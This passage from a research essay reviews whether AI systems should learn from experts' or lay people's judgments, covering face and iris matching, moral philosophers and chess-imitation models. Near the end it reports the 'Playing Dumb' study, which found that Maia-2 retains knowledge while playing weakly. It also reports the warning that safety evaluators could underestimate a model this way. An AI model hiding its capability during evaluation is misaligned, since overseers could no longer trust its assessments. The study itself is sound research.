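A machine can also learn from where people look instead of what they answer. Boyd, Bowyer and Czajka (2021), in *Human-Aided Saliency Maps Improve Generalization of Deep Learning*, asked 150 people without relevant training to tell normal images of living irises from abnormal ones, such as printouts, glass eyes and diseased eyes. Participants also marked at least five regions that supported each decision. The researchers kept the markings only when the answer was correct, and blurred the parts of the image that few people had marked:

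σ = (σ_max (1 − ρ))⁴ / σ_max³

Here σ is the width of the blur, σ_max is the maximum width, and ρ is the share of participants who marked the region. With a maximum of 16, a region nobody marked gets a blur of 16, and a region half the participants marked gets a blur of only 1.

A network trained on 765 of these marked images had an average error rate of 16.37 percent on the test from an international competition, whose winner had an error rate of 29.78 percent. When the same network was trained on the same images without the markings, its error rate was 48.37 percent, close to guessing, even though its training included uniformly blurred copies. Training on about 93,000 unmarked images reduced the error rate to 11.1 percent, so the markings seem to be most useful when images are scarce.

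The participants correctly classified only 56 percent of the normal irises, but the network trained with their markings wrongly rejected fewer than 9 percent of the normal irises in the competition test. The two results come from different images, so they are not directly comparable. They do show that a machine need not inherit people's error rate if people only show it where to look and the correct labels come from elsewhere. But the method needs those labels both to train the network and to discard markings from people who answered wrongly.

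A follow-up, *Training Better Deep Learning Models Using Human Saliency* (Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues, 2024), left the images sharp and changed the training score. The network lost points for wrong answers and for relying on different regions from those people had used. The table shows the AUC for one type of network with the best settings.

| Task | Human guidance | Without guidance | With guidance |
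|---|---|---|---|
| Telling real from generated faces | Markings by lay people | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Telling genuine from fake irises | Markings by lay people | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Finding abnormal chest X-rays | Eye movements of radiologists | 0.73 | 0.76 |

The gain was largest with lay people's markings and smallest with radiologists' eye movements, but the tasks differed too much to show that lay people are better guides. Part of the gain on faces came from directing the network to the face. An automatic outline of the face raised the AUC to 0.62 without human markings, and a finer version raised it to 0.67.

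A newer test casts doubt on the value of hand markings. In *VISER*, Dowling, Piland and colleagues (2026) reused the iris markings from the 2021 study and left one type of abnormal iris out of training each time. At a threshold that rejected 1 percent of genuine irises, a network trained without human guidance accepted an average of 78 percent of the unfamiliar type. Networks trained with the hand markings did 1 to 3 points worse, and networks trained with eye-tracking data did 8 to 11 points better. These results may conflict with the 2024 results partly because the 2024 study used AUC instead of a strict threshold. Dowling and colleagues also suspect that the instruction to mark five regions made the markings less useful, because someone who had used only two regions would have had to invent three more.

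None of these experiments compared experts with lay people as guides for a network. *VISER* used eye-tracking maps averaged across both groups. *GazeXPErT* (2026), which found that doctors' eye movements helped a network outline tumors on scans, also combined experienced readers with trainees. There is some reason to separate experts from non-experts. In *AutoSIGHT*, Dowling, Porubcin and Czajka (2025) recorded the eye movements of both groups as they judged iris images, and trained software to tell the groups apart. The software reached an AUC of 0.83 with up to 30 seconds of viewing. They argue that markings from people of mixed skill may steer a network towards features an expert would ignore. They propose training on expert eye movements instead, but did not test whether this produces a better network.

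### Expert and lay teachers

Studies of medical images show that a network can pick up one expert's habits. *Deep learning from multiple experts improves identification of amyloid neuropathologies* trained a separate network on each of five experts' labels for protein deposits in brain tissue. Each network reproduced its expert's labels well, and the pattern of agreement between the networks' labels was much the same as between the experts'.

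A network trained on an expert's labels is not always better than one trained on a novice's. In *Toward a generalizable machine learning workflow for neurodegenerative disease staging*, Vizcarra, Pearce and colleagues (2023) trained a separate network on the labels of each of five experts and three novices, who had marked tangles of protein in brain tissue. They scored the networks with F1, which penalizes both missed tangles and false detections and has a perfect score of 1. The networks averaged 0.36 when trained on experts' labels and 0.37 when trained on novices' labels. Both the best network (0.48) and the worst (0.25) were trained on experts' labels, so the choice of expert made more difference than the choice between experts and novices.

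A network trained on labels that combined several of these networks' predictions scored 0.59. Combining the predictions may have helped, but this network also learned from about ten times as many image regions as each of the others. The comparison between experts and novices also has problems, because each person labeled mostly different regions. One of the project's novices drew the reference labels for the test, and although an expert then checked them, this could have favored the networks trained on novices' labels.

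The closest thing to a direct comparison comes from geology. In *CRACKS* (Prabhushankar, Kokilepersaud and colleagues, 2024), 26 novices, eight graduate students with some experience of seismic data and one geophysicist marked faults (breaks in rock layers) on the same 400 images from beneath the North Sea. The researchers trained networks on different sets of labels and scored how well each network found the faults the geophysicist had marked.

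| Labels used for training | Detection score |
|---|---|
| Novices | 0.219 |
| Graduate students | 0.278 |
| Novices and students combined | 0.354 |
| Geophysicist | 0.425 |
| Novices, then geophysicist | 0.460 |
| Graduate students, then geophysicist | 0.466 |

Combining the less expert labels helped, as it should if some of their errors were scattered. But the network trained on only about a tenth of the geophysicist's labels still did better. The best detection scores came from training on many less expert labels first and then on a few expert ones. A developer with a small budget for forensic examiners could try the same order with faces.

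However, the scoring favors the expert. Nobody dug up the rock to check where the faults were, so the geophysicist's own labels served as the correct answers. A network trained on a geophysicist who often made the same mistake would have scored higher by repeating it. On the training images, the geophysicist marked only 14 percent of faults as certain, compared with 48 percent for the novices, but the networks couldn't learn this caution because the researchers treated certain and uncertain faults alike. A developer who trained on examiners' answers in the same way would lose their hesitant ratings too.

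Nobody seems to have tested this directly for faces, by training one network on examiners' judgments and another on lay people's judgments of the same photographs, then scoring both against the true identities. The test would need faces from several populations and should report the kinds of error as well as the accuracy. Adding a third network trained on super-recognizers' judgments would show whether it also learns to make their confident false matches.

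### Similarity to people and learning from few examples

Some developers want a machine to judge which things are alike as people do, hoping it will then learn new categories from fewer examples. Sucholutsky and Griffiths argue that this benefit follows a U-shape, so that a machine learns best when its agreement with people is either high or low, and worst when it is in between.

Their theory imagines a teacher who describes a new object to a student by answering questions such as "is it closer to B than to C?" The student's own sense of similarity contradicts the teacher's on a share ε of these questions. The useful information in each answer, in bits, is

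C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

If they disagree on 10 percent of questions, the student needs at least 1.9 answers to get one bit of useful information. At 30 percent the student needs at least 8.4, and at 50 percent the answers carry no information. At 90 percent the student again needs at least 1.9, because a student who knows that the teacher's answers are nearly always reversed can flip them.

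Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 image recognition models with more than 425,000 human judgments of similarity. The models most like people learned new categories best, and those in the middle tended to do worse than those least like people. The pattern also appeared on photographs chosen because they fool most models. By one measure of similarity, the five models most like people identified 60 percent of these photographs correctly, the five least like people identified 31 percent, and five near the average identified 10 percent.

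These results fit the theory only loosely. The formula puts the worst point at 50 percent agreement, but the analysis measured each model's distance from the average of the models tested, which need not be 50 percent. Models from the same family also clustered together. One family, BEiT, had very low similarity to people and learned well from few examples, perhaps because of its design or training. The low-similarity end of the U may therefore partly reflect which models were tested. Similarity to people predicted about 20 percent of the variation in learning from a single example, and the relationship was weaker for pictures of clothes and weaker still for handwritten digits.

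If the pattern holds for faces, making a network slightly more human-like could make it worse at learning new faces. Closely matching people's similarity judgments would also help only where those judgments are accurate. White viewers may see two Asian strangers as more alike than they are, and a network that closely matched those viewers could have trouble telling the strangers apart. Sucholutsky and Griffiths warn that models like this may reflect or even amplify social biases in human data. They also measured similarity to the combined judgments of about 1,200 people, which may not match any one person's judgments.

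## The argument for imitating experts

Since a machine picks up both the skills and the mistakes of the people it imitates, the obvious advice is to choose the most skilled people. The argument for doing so has five premises:

1. Experts judge better than lay people.
2. Experts owe their advantage to a strategy that others can copy.
3. The strategy also suits a machine.
4. Developers can identify the experts.
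5. No better teacher is available.

If all five premises are true, developers should train machines to imitate experts. The two premises about strategy are needed only if a developer wants the machine to inspect faces as an expert does, not just reproduce experts' answers.

For face matching, the argument mostly fails because an AI can learn better from photographs with known identities than from any person. The argument looks more promising for judgments without known correct answers, but in those cases it is hard to tell who the experts are.

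### Whether experts judge better

Forensic facial examiners and super-recognizers match faces more accurately than lay people. In *A Forensic Facial Examiner and Professional Team Advantage*, Noyes et al. (2025) tested 61 examiners and 39 professional teams and found that the examiners' lead also holds when the people pictured wear face masks.

But expertise can be narrower than it sounds. *Selecting police super-recognisers* reports follow-up tests of 38 super-recognizers from the New South Wales Police Force in Australia. They beat students by 23 percentage points when they could see only the face, and by 13 points when they could see only the body. In another test, participants studied faces pasted onto scenes, then said which faces they had seen before and whether each was on its original scene. Super-recognizers recognized 64 percent of the faces and students 50 percent, but the two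 groups did about equally well on the scenes, at 64 and 63 percent correct. Police therefore have little reason to trust a super-recognizer more than anyone else to remember where they have seen a suspect before.

Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, call this pattern "fractionated expertise" and believe it is normal among professionals. They had expected to disagree about experts, since Kahneman was known for studying errors of judgment and Klein for studying skilled firefighters. One of their examples is auditors, who may be good at checking accounts receivable but much worse at noticing signs of fraud. The premise that experts judge better is therefore safe only for a particular task and, because of the other-race effect, a particular population of faces.

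### Whether others can copy the strategy

The examiners' method is easy to write down. In *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?*, Towler, Kemp and colleagues (2019) reviewed eleven professional courses, all of which taught people to break a face into parts and compare the parts. A developer could program a machine to follow these instructions, but this would help only if examiners are accurate because they follow them.

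The researchers tested four courses, with discouraging results. Two one-hour online courses and a half-day course did not improve accuracy, though 93 percent of the trainees on the half-day course believed they had improved. A three-day course based on the examiners' method improved scores on two tests with good photographs, but not on a test that resembled real casework, where the trainees scored 72 percent afterwards and an untrained control group scored 71 percent.

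The courses may fail because they don't tell people which features to compare first. Towler, Keshwa and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnostic Feature Training Improves Face Matching Accuracy*, tried to fix this. In an earlier study, examiners had rated how alike 11 features were in each pair of faces, and the researchers had calculated how well each rating predicted the correct answer. The best predictors were the ears and facial marks, such as scars and freckles. Lay people considered these only moderately useful and prioritized the eyes and face shape.

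The researchers then told 20 students to concentrate on ears and facial marks. Another 20 learned to concentrate on the mouth and face shape, and a control group of 20 learned about resolving conflicts. Six minutes of training on ears and marks raised the average AUC from 0.83 to 0.88, a gain about half the size of the examiners' usual lead. The other two groups did not improve.

The true gain may be smaller, because the students who learned about ears and marks started 0.04 below the control group and finished only 0.03 above it. But the result held when the analysis adjusted for starting scores, and a second experiment supports it. In *Masked face identification is improved by diagnostic feature training*, Carragher, Towler and colleagues (2022) gave the same training to people matching masked faces. The training took most of them less than two minutes and improved their performance by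 about 5 percent.

Part of the examiners' skill therefore seems to be knowledge that someone can pass on in a few sentences. The rest may come from mentoring, feedback on their decisions, or talent they had before training. Comparing features one at a time may do little to prevent false matches. In *Feature instructions improve face-matching accuracy*, rating 11 features before each decision made people more accurate on same-person pairs but not on different-person pairs.

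Super-recognition is much harder to teach. Dunn and colleagues cite evidence that face recognition ability stays stable over time and is hard to improve with training. But a machine can learn from examples without instructions, so it may be able to pick up a skill that people can't teach each other.

Kahneman and Klein describe a study from 1970 that gives some support to this idea. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic from their scores on the 11 scales of a personality test. He then fitted a formula to each clinician's judgments:

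prediction = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₁₁x₁₁

Here each x is the patient's score on one scale, and each b is a weight chosen to reproduce that clinician's judgments as closely as possible. On new patients, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they copied. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to the formulas' consistency, since clinicians often give different answers for the same scores. Goldberg didn't need the correct diagnoses or the clinicians' explanations of their reasoning to fit the formulas.

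A network trained on super-recognizers' ratings might benefit in the same way. However, a photograph contains far more information than 11 scores, so the network would need many more examples. It would also reproduce any systematic mistakes in the ratings.

A developer would also have to decide how long super-recognizers may look at each pair of faces. In the New South Wales study, when participants had two seconds to look, turning the faces upside down lowered super-recognizers' AUC by 0.18, about as much as it lowered students' and more than it lowered examiners'. With 30 seconds, super-recognizers' AUC dropped by 0.11, about the same as examiners' and less than students'. The researchers suggest that super-recognizers adapt their strategy to the task. If so, a machine could learn one strategy from their quick ratings and another from their slow ones.

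### Whether the strategy suits a machine

A face recognition network receives the whole image at once, with every part equally sharp. A super-recognizer's gaze habits therefore help with choosing where to look, which people have to do but the network doesn't.

The reconstruction study does not contradict this. Super-recognizers' gaze gave the networks a small advantage, but only over other partial and blurred views of the same faces. The networks also did better when the viewers had seen more of the face at once. If a network can be given the complete photograph, there is little reason to limit it to the parts that a super-recognizer would have looked at.

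Dunn and colleagues point out that the networks researchers use to model face recognition have no component that selects what to sample. They suggest training such components on human gaze, but they aim to build more realistic models of human vision. For a developer who only cares about accuracy, gaze data seems most useful when training images are scarce, as in the iris experiments, or perhaps when something covers part of the face.

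The examiners' knowledge may be easier to transfer because it concerns which parts of a face are informative. A mole can help identify someone whether a person or a machine examines it. But a network that shrinks every face to 112 by 112 pixels may lose a small mole, and a tight crop may cut off the ears. More training can't recover these details if they are removed before the network receives the image. An engineer who learned from examiners could use larger images or add close-ups of the ears, without making the network imitate anyone's eye movements. The training experiments tested only people, so it is not known whether this would improve a modern network.

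The examiners' caution in answering "inconclusive" when the evidence is poor should suit a machine too, because it does not stem from the limits of the human eye.

### Whether developers can identify the experts

To find super-recognizers, the New South Wales police invited about 17,000 staff to take three online tests, and 1,670 completed all three. The researchers then applied a weaker rule, which required an average score at least 1.7 standard deviations above the norm, and a stricter rule, which required a score that high on every test. The table shows how many people qualified under each rule and how much they outperformed ordinary participants in later laboratory tests.

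| Rule | People who qualified | Lead in face matching | Lead in face memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| High average score | 54 | 22% | 12% |
| High score on all three tests | 15 | 28% | 17% |

The leads come from the 38 people who took the laboratory tests, including 11 who met the stricter rule. Only ten of the 38 reached the 1.7 mark in both matching and memory, and twelve reached it in neither.

Some drop was to be expected because these people were selected for their high scores. If scores on two tests have a correlation of 0.7, people who score 2 standard deviations above the mean on the first will average about 1.4 above it on the second. A developer should therefore test candidates again before paying them to label thousands of photographs.

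Other researchers use other rules. *Individuals who are ‘super recognisers’ show superior performance on independent measures* required scores more than 1.96 standard deviations above average on at least two of three tests. Many studies have used only one test, a practice that *Psychophysical profiles in super-recognizers* criticizes. Bate and colleagues report that some studies using the long version of the Cambridge Face Memory Test require 90 points out of 102 and others 95, probably because the people who provided the norms differed in age and in whether they took the test online.

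A laboratory label is also only a rough guide to how well someone does police work. Ramon and Vowels trained a program to predict which of the Berlin officers met the laboratory standard for super-recognizers, using their scores on police tests. Its balanced accuracy was 65 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A candidate's score on the task the machine will perform is more useful to a developer than the label.

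Job titles in this field can be misleading, although examiners seem easier to identify because they have a profession. Towler and colleagues distinguish examiners from facial reviewers, who quickly compare large numbers of faces, for example at borders. Their 2019 paper describes a study in which passport officers searched for a person among similar faces and were wrong on more than half of their decisions, no better than untrained people. Studies of reviewers have also found no improvement with years of experience. Many organizations still treat attending a training course as proof of competence, and courts have accepted training as evidence of expertise.

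### When to trust an expert's intuition

Kahneman and Klein give two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and the expert must have had a chance to learn those cues through practice and good feedback. A nurse who has cared for many sick infants may notice an infection before a blood test detects it, because infections produce early signs and the nurse soon finds out who was ill. Long-term political forecasting fails the first condition. In one large study, experts predicted political events no better than untrained newspaper readers.

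Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence is a poor sign that these conditions are met. People can feel just as sure of an intuition that comes from a misleading shortcut as of one that comes from skill. They also describe "wicked" environments, where people learn the wrong lesson from experience. An early twentieth-century doctor believed he could sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and made his predictions come true.

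Face matching meets the first condition, because a person's ears and scars change fairly little. Whether it meets the second depends on the job. A border officer who lets an impostor through will probably never hear about it. An examiner whose report helps convict someone may take the conviction as proof that the report was right, even though the jury relied on the report. That is close to the doctor's situation. Proficiency tests with known answers avoid this problem, and mentors can help too. This may explain why examiners, who get more mentoring and feedback, do better than reviewers.

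The two conditions help a developer decide whom to consider, but they don't guarantee skill. Someone can have years of good feedback and still learn little from it.

### Whether a better teacher is available

For face matching, known identities are usually better training data than expert judgments, because even excellent examiners make some mistakes. Networks trained on known identities have made no errors on tests where people did poorly, so developers don't need experts to label which pairs match.

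Examiners' ratings are still useful because they show, at least roughly, whether a photograph contains enough evidence to justify a conclusion, which identity labels do not. But a developer can again use known identities to measure how often a network is right at each level of similarity, and make it answer "inconclusive" when the error rate is too high. This avoids any mistakes that examiners make about their own reliability.

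The argument for imitating experts is therefore strongest where there is no answer key, but an answer key is also the best way to identify experts. Without one, a developer has to rely on reputation, qualifications or agreement among colleagues. Kahneman and Klein note that researchers who study skilled professionals often identify experts by their peers' judgment. This works reasonably well for firefighters, whose colleagues can see how far a fire spread, but less well if a whole profession shares a mistake that nobody can see.

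The argument works best when correct answers exist but are scarce or expensive. Suppose a hospital can confirm a diagnosis only by surgery, and has confirmed 200 cases. The developer can test 50 doctors on those cases, choose the best ones, and have them label 20,000 others. A doctor who is right 85 percent of the time will usually score between 80 and 90 percent on this test. The test can therefore separate good doctors from mediocre ones, but not the best from the second best. This works only if the confirmed cases resemble the others. If surgeons operate only on severe cases, a doctor who does well on the test may still be poor at recognizing mild disease.

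### Moral judgment as a test case

The most obvious experts on moral questions are professional philosophers, many of whom spend their careers on them. These questions have no agreed answers, but researchers can still test how reliable philosophers' verdicts are by changing the order in which philosophers read several stories. The order cannot change whether an act in one of the stories is wrong, so if it changes their verdicts, something irrelevant has influenced them.

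Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave this test to professional philosophers and two comparison groups. Some scenarios concerned the doctrine of double effect, which holds that causing harm as a means to an end is worse than causing it as a foreseen side effect. In a well-known example, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and someone can either divert it onto a track where it will kill one person or stop it by pushing a person in front of it. Other scenarios contrasted harmful acts with failures to act, or described people who behaved alike but caused different amounts of harm through luck.

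The order of the scenarios influenced the philosophers' judgments roughly as much as other people's. It also substantially influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. This is more troubling than the shifts in individual judgments, because philosophers often use principles to correct their first reactions to a scenario.

Philosophers had already developed a reply to experiments of this kind, called the expertise defense. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* explains that most of the early experiments had tested lay people. Defenders argued that the results might not apply to trained philosophers, and that the critics had to prove that they did. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment was one of the first attempts to prove this.

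Tobia et al. point out that the defense requires philosophers' intuitions to be both different from other people's and better, meaning less influenced by irrelevant factors. They tested whether people judge an act differently when the person who must act in a scenario is the reader rather than someone else. The philosophers' answers sometimes differed from other people's, but the results gave no reason to think the philosophers' answers were more reliable.

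Another possible reply is that philosophers are skilled at careful argument, not at quick reactions to puzzles. Schwitzgebel and Cushman examined this in a 2015 follow-up, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*. They made some participants wait and encouraged them to think about other versions of the case before answering. This did not reduce the effects of order or wording. The effects were also no smaller among people who already had a stable opinion or reported expertise on the issue.

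This weakens the reply but does not refute it, since a short delay is very different from months of argument with colleagues. Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann later found some evidence in the philosophers' favor when they tested expert ethicists and lay people for five well-known biases. The ethicists also showed some of the biases, but had a slight advantage in some cases. A slight advantage in consistency is a weak basis for choosing whom a machine should imitate, especially because consistent judgments can still be wrong.

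Moral philosophy is also a poor fit for the conditions that make intuition trustworthy. A philosopher who gives the wrong verdict on the trolley case never finds out. Feedback comes from other philosophers, who may reward a clever defense of a false view. Some parts of moral advice do have real feedback, such as predicting whether an apology will repair a friendship. A developer might reasonably look for experts on those parts, who may be mediators or counselors rather than philosophers.

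*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, a 2025 study by Dillion and colleagues, shows how difficult it is to compare sources of moral advice without agreed right answers. Americans rated advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column.

This doesn't establish that developers no longer need ethicists as teachers, because the study measured what lay people thought of the advice. If their ratings are a reliable guide to good advice, lay people can already recognize it, and a developer could train a machine on their ratings directly. Otherwise, the study doesn't show that the model's advice was better, since the readers may have preferred its tone, for example. Either way, the study gives little support to imitating ethicists in particular.

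Ethicists also disagree about basic questions. When two face examiners disagree, a developer can find out which is more reliable by testing them on pairs of photographs with known answers. No such test exists for choosing between an ethicist who thinks only consequences matter and one who thinks some acts are wrong whatever their consequences, so a developer who copies either one takes a side. Copying the majority does not avoid the problem, because the majority depends on whom the developer counts as an ethicist.

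### Which face expert to copy

A developer who still wants to copy a face expert has to choose between examiners and super-recognizers. The best choice depends partly on which errors do the most harm and partly on whether anyone will have to explain the machine's conclusions. A court usually has no simple way to check a match but must still decide how much weight to give it.

Examiners are the better model for courts. In their 2023 comparison of experts, Towler and colleagues note that comparing one feature at a time suits the legal requirement that expert witnesses explain how they reached a decision. If an examiner relies on a mole, the defense can ask another expert whether it is a mole or a flaw in the photograph, but the defense has much less to examine if a super-recognizer just has a strong impression that two images show the same man. Hahn and colleagues add that courts trust examiners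 partly because people expect them to have had extensive training and mentoring. A machine that copies an examiner's answers has had neither, so it should not automatically receive the same trust.

The best human model might be a super-recognizer who has trained as an examiner. Studies of fingerprint experts offer some support for this, because people who were better at matching fingerprints before training also tended to be better afterwards. But the New South Wales researchers say it is unclear whether super-recognizers would respond well to forensic training.

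A machine that copies examiners' answers would not necessarily learn their method, just as the machine in the earlier example could match a person's ratings by relying on the hairline. If a separate program then wrote a convincing report about a mole, the report would describe an examiner's reasoning, not the network's. A developer can test for this by digitally removing the mole from the image and running the comparison again. If the score stays the same, the mole probably had little effect on the machine's conclusion, and a court should not be told that the conclusion relied on it.

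## The argument for imitating lay people

Lay people match faces less accurately than experts, so a developer who only wants correct matches has little reason to imitate them, unless the lay people know a population of faces that the experts don't. But a developer may also want a machine to imitate lay people so that it can predict what they will perceive or do, be understood by them, or represent them in a decision that affects them. These aims call for different machines. A prediction of lay people's judgments should include their mistakes, but the same mistakes can do harm in a decision.

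### Predicting what people will see

A machine meant to predict how ordinary viewers will react should give the answers they would give, even when those answers are wrong. This argument assumes that the people who supply the judgments resemble those viewers, and that nobody treats the prediction as a fact about who is in the picture.

Huang and colleagues built AlignFace, the model trained on people's choices between edited photographs, for this purpose. Engineers can use it to check privacy filters, digital makeup and photo editors. The photographs formed 480 triplets, each with an original and two edits. Every edit changed 3 to 15 of 20 facial attributes, which included features such as lip color and nose size and aspects of layout such as jaw width and the distance between the pupils. The 78 participants judged overall resemblance, and another 611 chose by one attribute at a time.

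AlignFace first estimates how much two faces differ on each attribute, then adds up the effects:

distance = σ(β + f₁(c₁) + f₂(c₂) + … + f₂₀(c₂₀))

Here each c is the estimated difference on one attribute, each f is a curve learned for that attribute, β is a constant, and σ maps the total to a value between 0 and 1. The curves never slope downwards, so a larger difference in jaw width, for example, cannot make two faces count as more alike. The model calculates each edit's distance from the original and picks the closer one. An engineer can also see which attributes contributed most.

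AlignFace matched people's judgments 87 percent of the time, compared with about 75 percent for ArcFace, which was trained to identify people. This makes sense, because a network that identifies people should ignore a haircut, even though it can change how alike two pictures look. DreamSim, a general model of how alike images look to people, reached about 80 percent, and AlignFace's lead over it was not statistically significant. The researchers tested on only a fifth of their data, at most 96 triplets, so they could easily have missed a difference of this size.

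The 87 percent also excludes the triplets that divided the raters. On an evenly divided triplet, no answer can agree with more than half the raters. If a fifth of all triplets were evenly divided, a model that agreed with people on 87 percent of the others would score only about 80 percent overall. The divided cases matter in practice because a privacy filter that fools only half of someone's acquaintances has failed. For this use, predicting the share of viewers who still see a resemblance would be better than predicting the majority's choice.

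Huang and colleagues also analyzed white and Asian participants' judgments of own-group and other-group faces separately. Hair length was almost three times as important for own-group faces as for other-group faces, while skin texture was about five times as important for other-group faces. Some of this may reflect a general difference between white and Asian participants. Two thirds of the faces were white, so most own-group judgments came from white participants and most other-group judgments from Asian participants.

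AlignFace agreed with people less often on other-group faces. Huang and colleagues suggest that it had too few of these faces to learn from. But equal numbers of white and Asian participants judged randomly chosen triplets, so own-group and other-group judgments should have been about equally common overall. Perhaps people are less consistent when judging other-group faces. The 20 attributes explained 52 percent of the variation in own-group judgments and 48 percent in other-group judgments, which fits this explanation, though the difference is small.

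A model of perception should include own-group bias, because the bias is part of what it has to predict. Suppose a Chinese woman puts a disguised photograph of herself online. Most white viewers think it shows someone else, but most Chinese viewers still recognize her. A model that predicted both reactions would show her that the disguise won't work on her family. If an airport gate used the same model to check passports, with white viewers as its target, it might let one Chinese woman travel on another's passport because white people find the two hard to tell apart. The model would have correctly predicted what white viewers see, but a passport check has to establish who the traveler is. AlignFace would be unsuitable for the gate anyway, since it learned only from edits of the same photograph and never from pictures of two different people.

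Prediction is a reason to imitate whoever will look at the picture, so the argument fails when the raters differ from the real viewers. Participants in this study compared unfamiliar faces side by side, but the people most likely to recognize the woman are her friends, who know her face well and don't need the original in front of them. If she is hiding from the police, the person whose judgment we need to predict may be a super-recognizer rather than a lay person.

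### Choosing the target with a setting

In chess, users can choose the skill level that a program imitates. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that predicts the move a person will play, including mistakes, from the position and both players' ratings. The network learned from 169 million Lichess games and sorts players into 11 rating bands, from below 1100 to 2000 and above. Some chess networks outplay the people they learned from, but for Maia-2 that would be a failure. The table shows how often several programs predicted the move a person actually played.

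| Program | Aim | Players rated up to 1600 | Players rated over 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish (best of three settings) | Win | 37% | 45% |
| Earlier Maia, trained on players rated about 1100 | Predict | 51% | 46% |
| Earlier Maia, trained on players rated about 1900 | Predict | 49% | 53% |
| Maia-2 | Predict | 52% | 54% |

Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs in the world, was the worst at predicting people's moves. Each of the two earlier Maia networks was better at predicting players close to the level it had learned from. Maia-2, a single network, did slightly better than both.

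Having one network also makes the predictions more consistent across ratings. The earlier networks were independent, so they might predict that players would solve a problem at one rating, blunder at the next and solve it again at the one after. Maia-2's estimated chance of the correct move rose steadily with rating in 27 percent of sampled positions, compared with 1 percent for the earlier networks. Real players improve fairly steadily, so Maia-2 models learning more realistically.

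*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced a successor, Maia-3. It predicted 57.1 percent of moves on a test of fast games, compared with 52.0 percent for Maia-2. Part of the gap may come from the test, because Maia-3 was trained on fast games and Maia-2 on slower ones. Maia-3 also receives the previous seven positions, which can reveal what a player is planning. A perfect score is impossible because the same player doesn't always choose the same move in the same position. *Matilda* (2026), which describes a program built on Maia-3, calls Maia-3 the most accurate predictor of human moves.

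Monroe and colleagues used the same network design to strengthen Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine, this time training it on games the engine had played against itself. The engine gained more than 100 rating points and beat Stockfish in several tournaments. The same design can therefore predict human moves or outplay humans, depending on its training data.

KataGo HumanSL, a similar program for Go, predicts moves from both players' ranks and the date of the match, according to *Policies of Multiple Skill Levels for Better Strength Estimation in Games* (2025). So a user could ask it to imitate a weak player of today or a strong player of an earlier period.

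### Being understood

Tang and colleagues, who developed Maia-2, also want to build machines that people can learn from. They point out that a strong engine can show players which move was better, but not how they could realistically have found it. The argument for imitation is that people understand a machine more easily when its judgments resemble theirs, and that this easier understanding is worth some loss of accuracy.

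The evidence for this is thin. In a randomized experiment on Lichess, people asked for a rematch 41.2 percent of the time after playing Maia-2 and 40.3 percent after playing the earlier Maia. A rematch request shows that someone enjoyed the game, not that they understood their opponent. Both models imitate people, so the experiment can't show whether imitation helped. Tang and colleagues left developing teaching aids to later work.

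A machine may not need to make people's mistakes to explain something to them. A chess tutor could use Stockfish to find the best move and Maia-2 to estimate whether a pupil rated 1300 would see it. If Maia-2 predicted that most players miss the move at 1300 and find it at 1500, the position would make a good next lesson. The tutor would need a model of the pupil, but its advice would come from Stockfish. A face matching system could also point out a scar that a juror had missed, and the juror could check it even if the system matched faces better than jurors do.

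Human-like mistakes can even mislead people about a machine. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at the lowest rating but finds the best move at higher ones. They trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, in Maia-2's internal activity. The classifiers' average accuracy was about 96 percent and barely changed with the rating, so the network still held the information when it played like a novice.

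The researchers then retrained only the last layer, which turns this activity into a move. On new positions, the share of best moves at ratings below 1200 rose from 14 to 83 percent. The layer might have learned some chess from the correct answers used to retrain it. But most of the gain remained when it was retrained only on activity from the highest rating, which suggests that much of the necessary information was still present at the novice setting.

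Maia-2 had information about the threat when it blundered, though someone watching might reasonably conclude that it had none. Jiao and colleagues warn that people who evaluate AI for safety could underestimate a model in the same way. The experiment doesn't show that Maia-2 differs from real novices, though, because novices may also know what a threat is and fail to act on it.

### How much lay people differ

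The many players who share a rating may have very different styles. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) adapted Maia-2 to individual players using only 20 games from each. This raised the share of moves Maia-2 predicted correctly from 51.4 to 53.2 percent. An earlier method needed 5,000 games per player for a similar gain, and fewer than 1 percent of Lichess players have played that many.

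People also differ in which images they find similar. Chong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Visual Brain Encoding Models with Individual Perceptual Similarity Judgments*, used data from eight people who had each arranged the same 100 photographs, placing similar ones close together. The researchers adapted DreamSim to each person by reweighting its image features. On photographs left out of this step, the average correlation with the person's own arrangement rose from 0.25 to 0.31, and it improved for all eight people. The correlation is still weak, and eight people is a very small sample.

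Chong and colleagues then adjusted models of each participant's brain activity to fit either the general or the personal version of DreamSim. Fitting to the general version brought the models closer to each person's judgments, but only fitting to the personal version made them show which participants judged alike. A machine can therefore become more human-like on average and still miss how people differ.

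Differences between people may or may not matter here, depending on whether people care about the same qualities to different degrees or like what others dislike. Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, tested both possibilities on ten public datasets with about 20,000 raters. For faces, differences of degree were enough to explain the judgments. For artworks, the main difference was a preference for abstract or figurative art, and 28 percent of raters fell on the opposite side from the average. A machine that imitated the average rater would get the direction of these raters' preference wrong. The figure depends on who is rating. When 129 students in Japan and China rated some of the same artworks, they differed much less.

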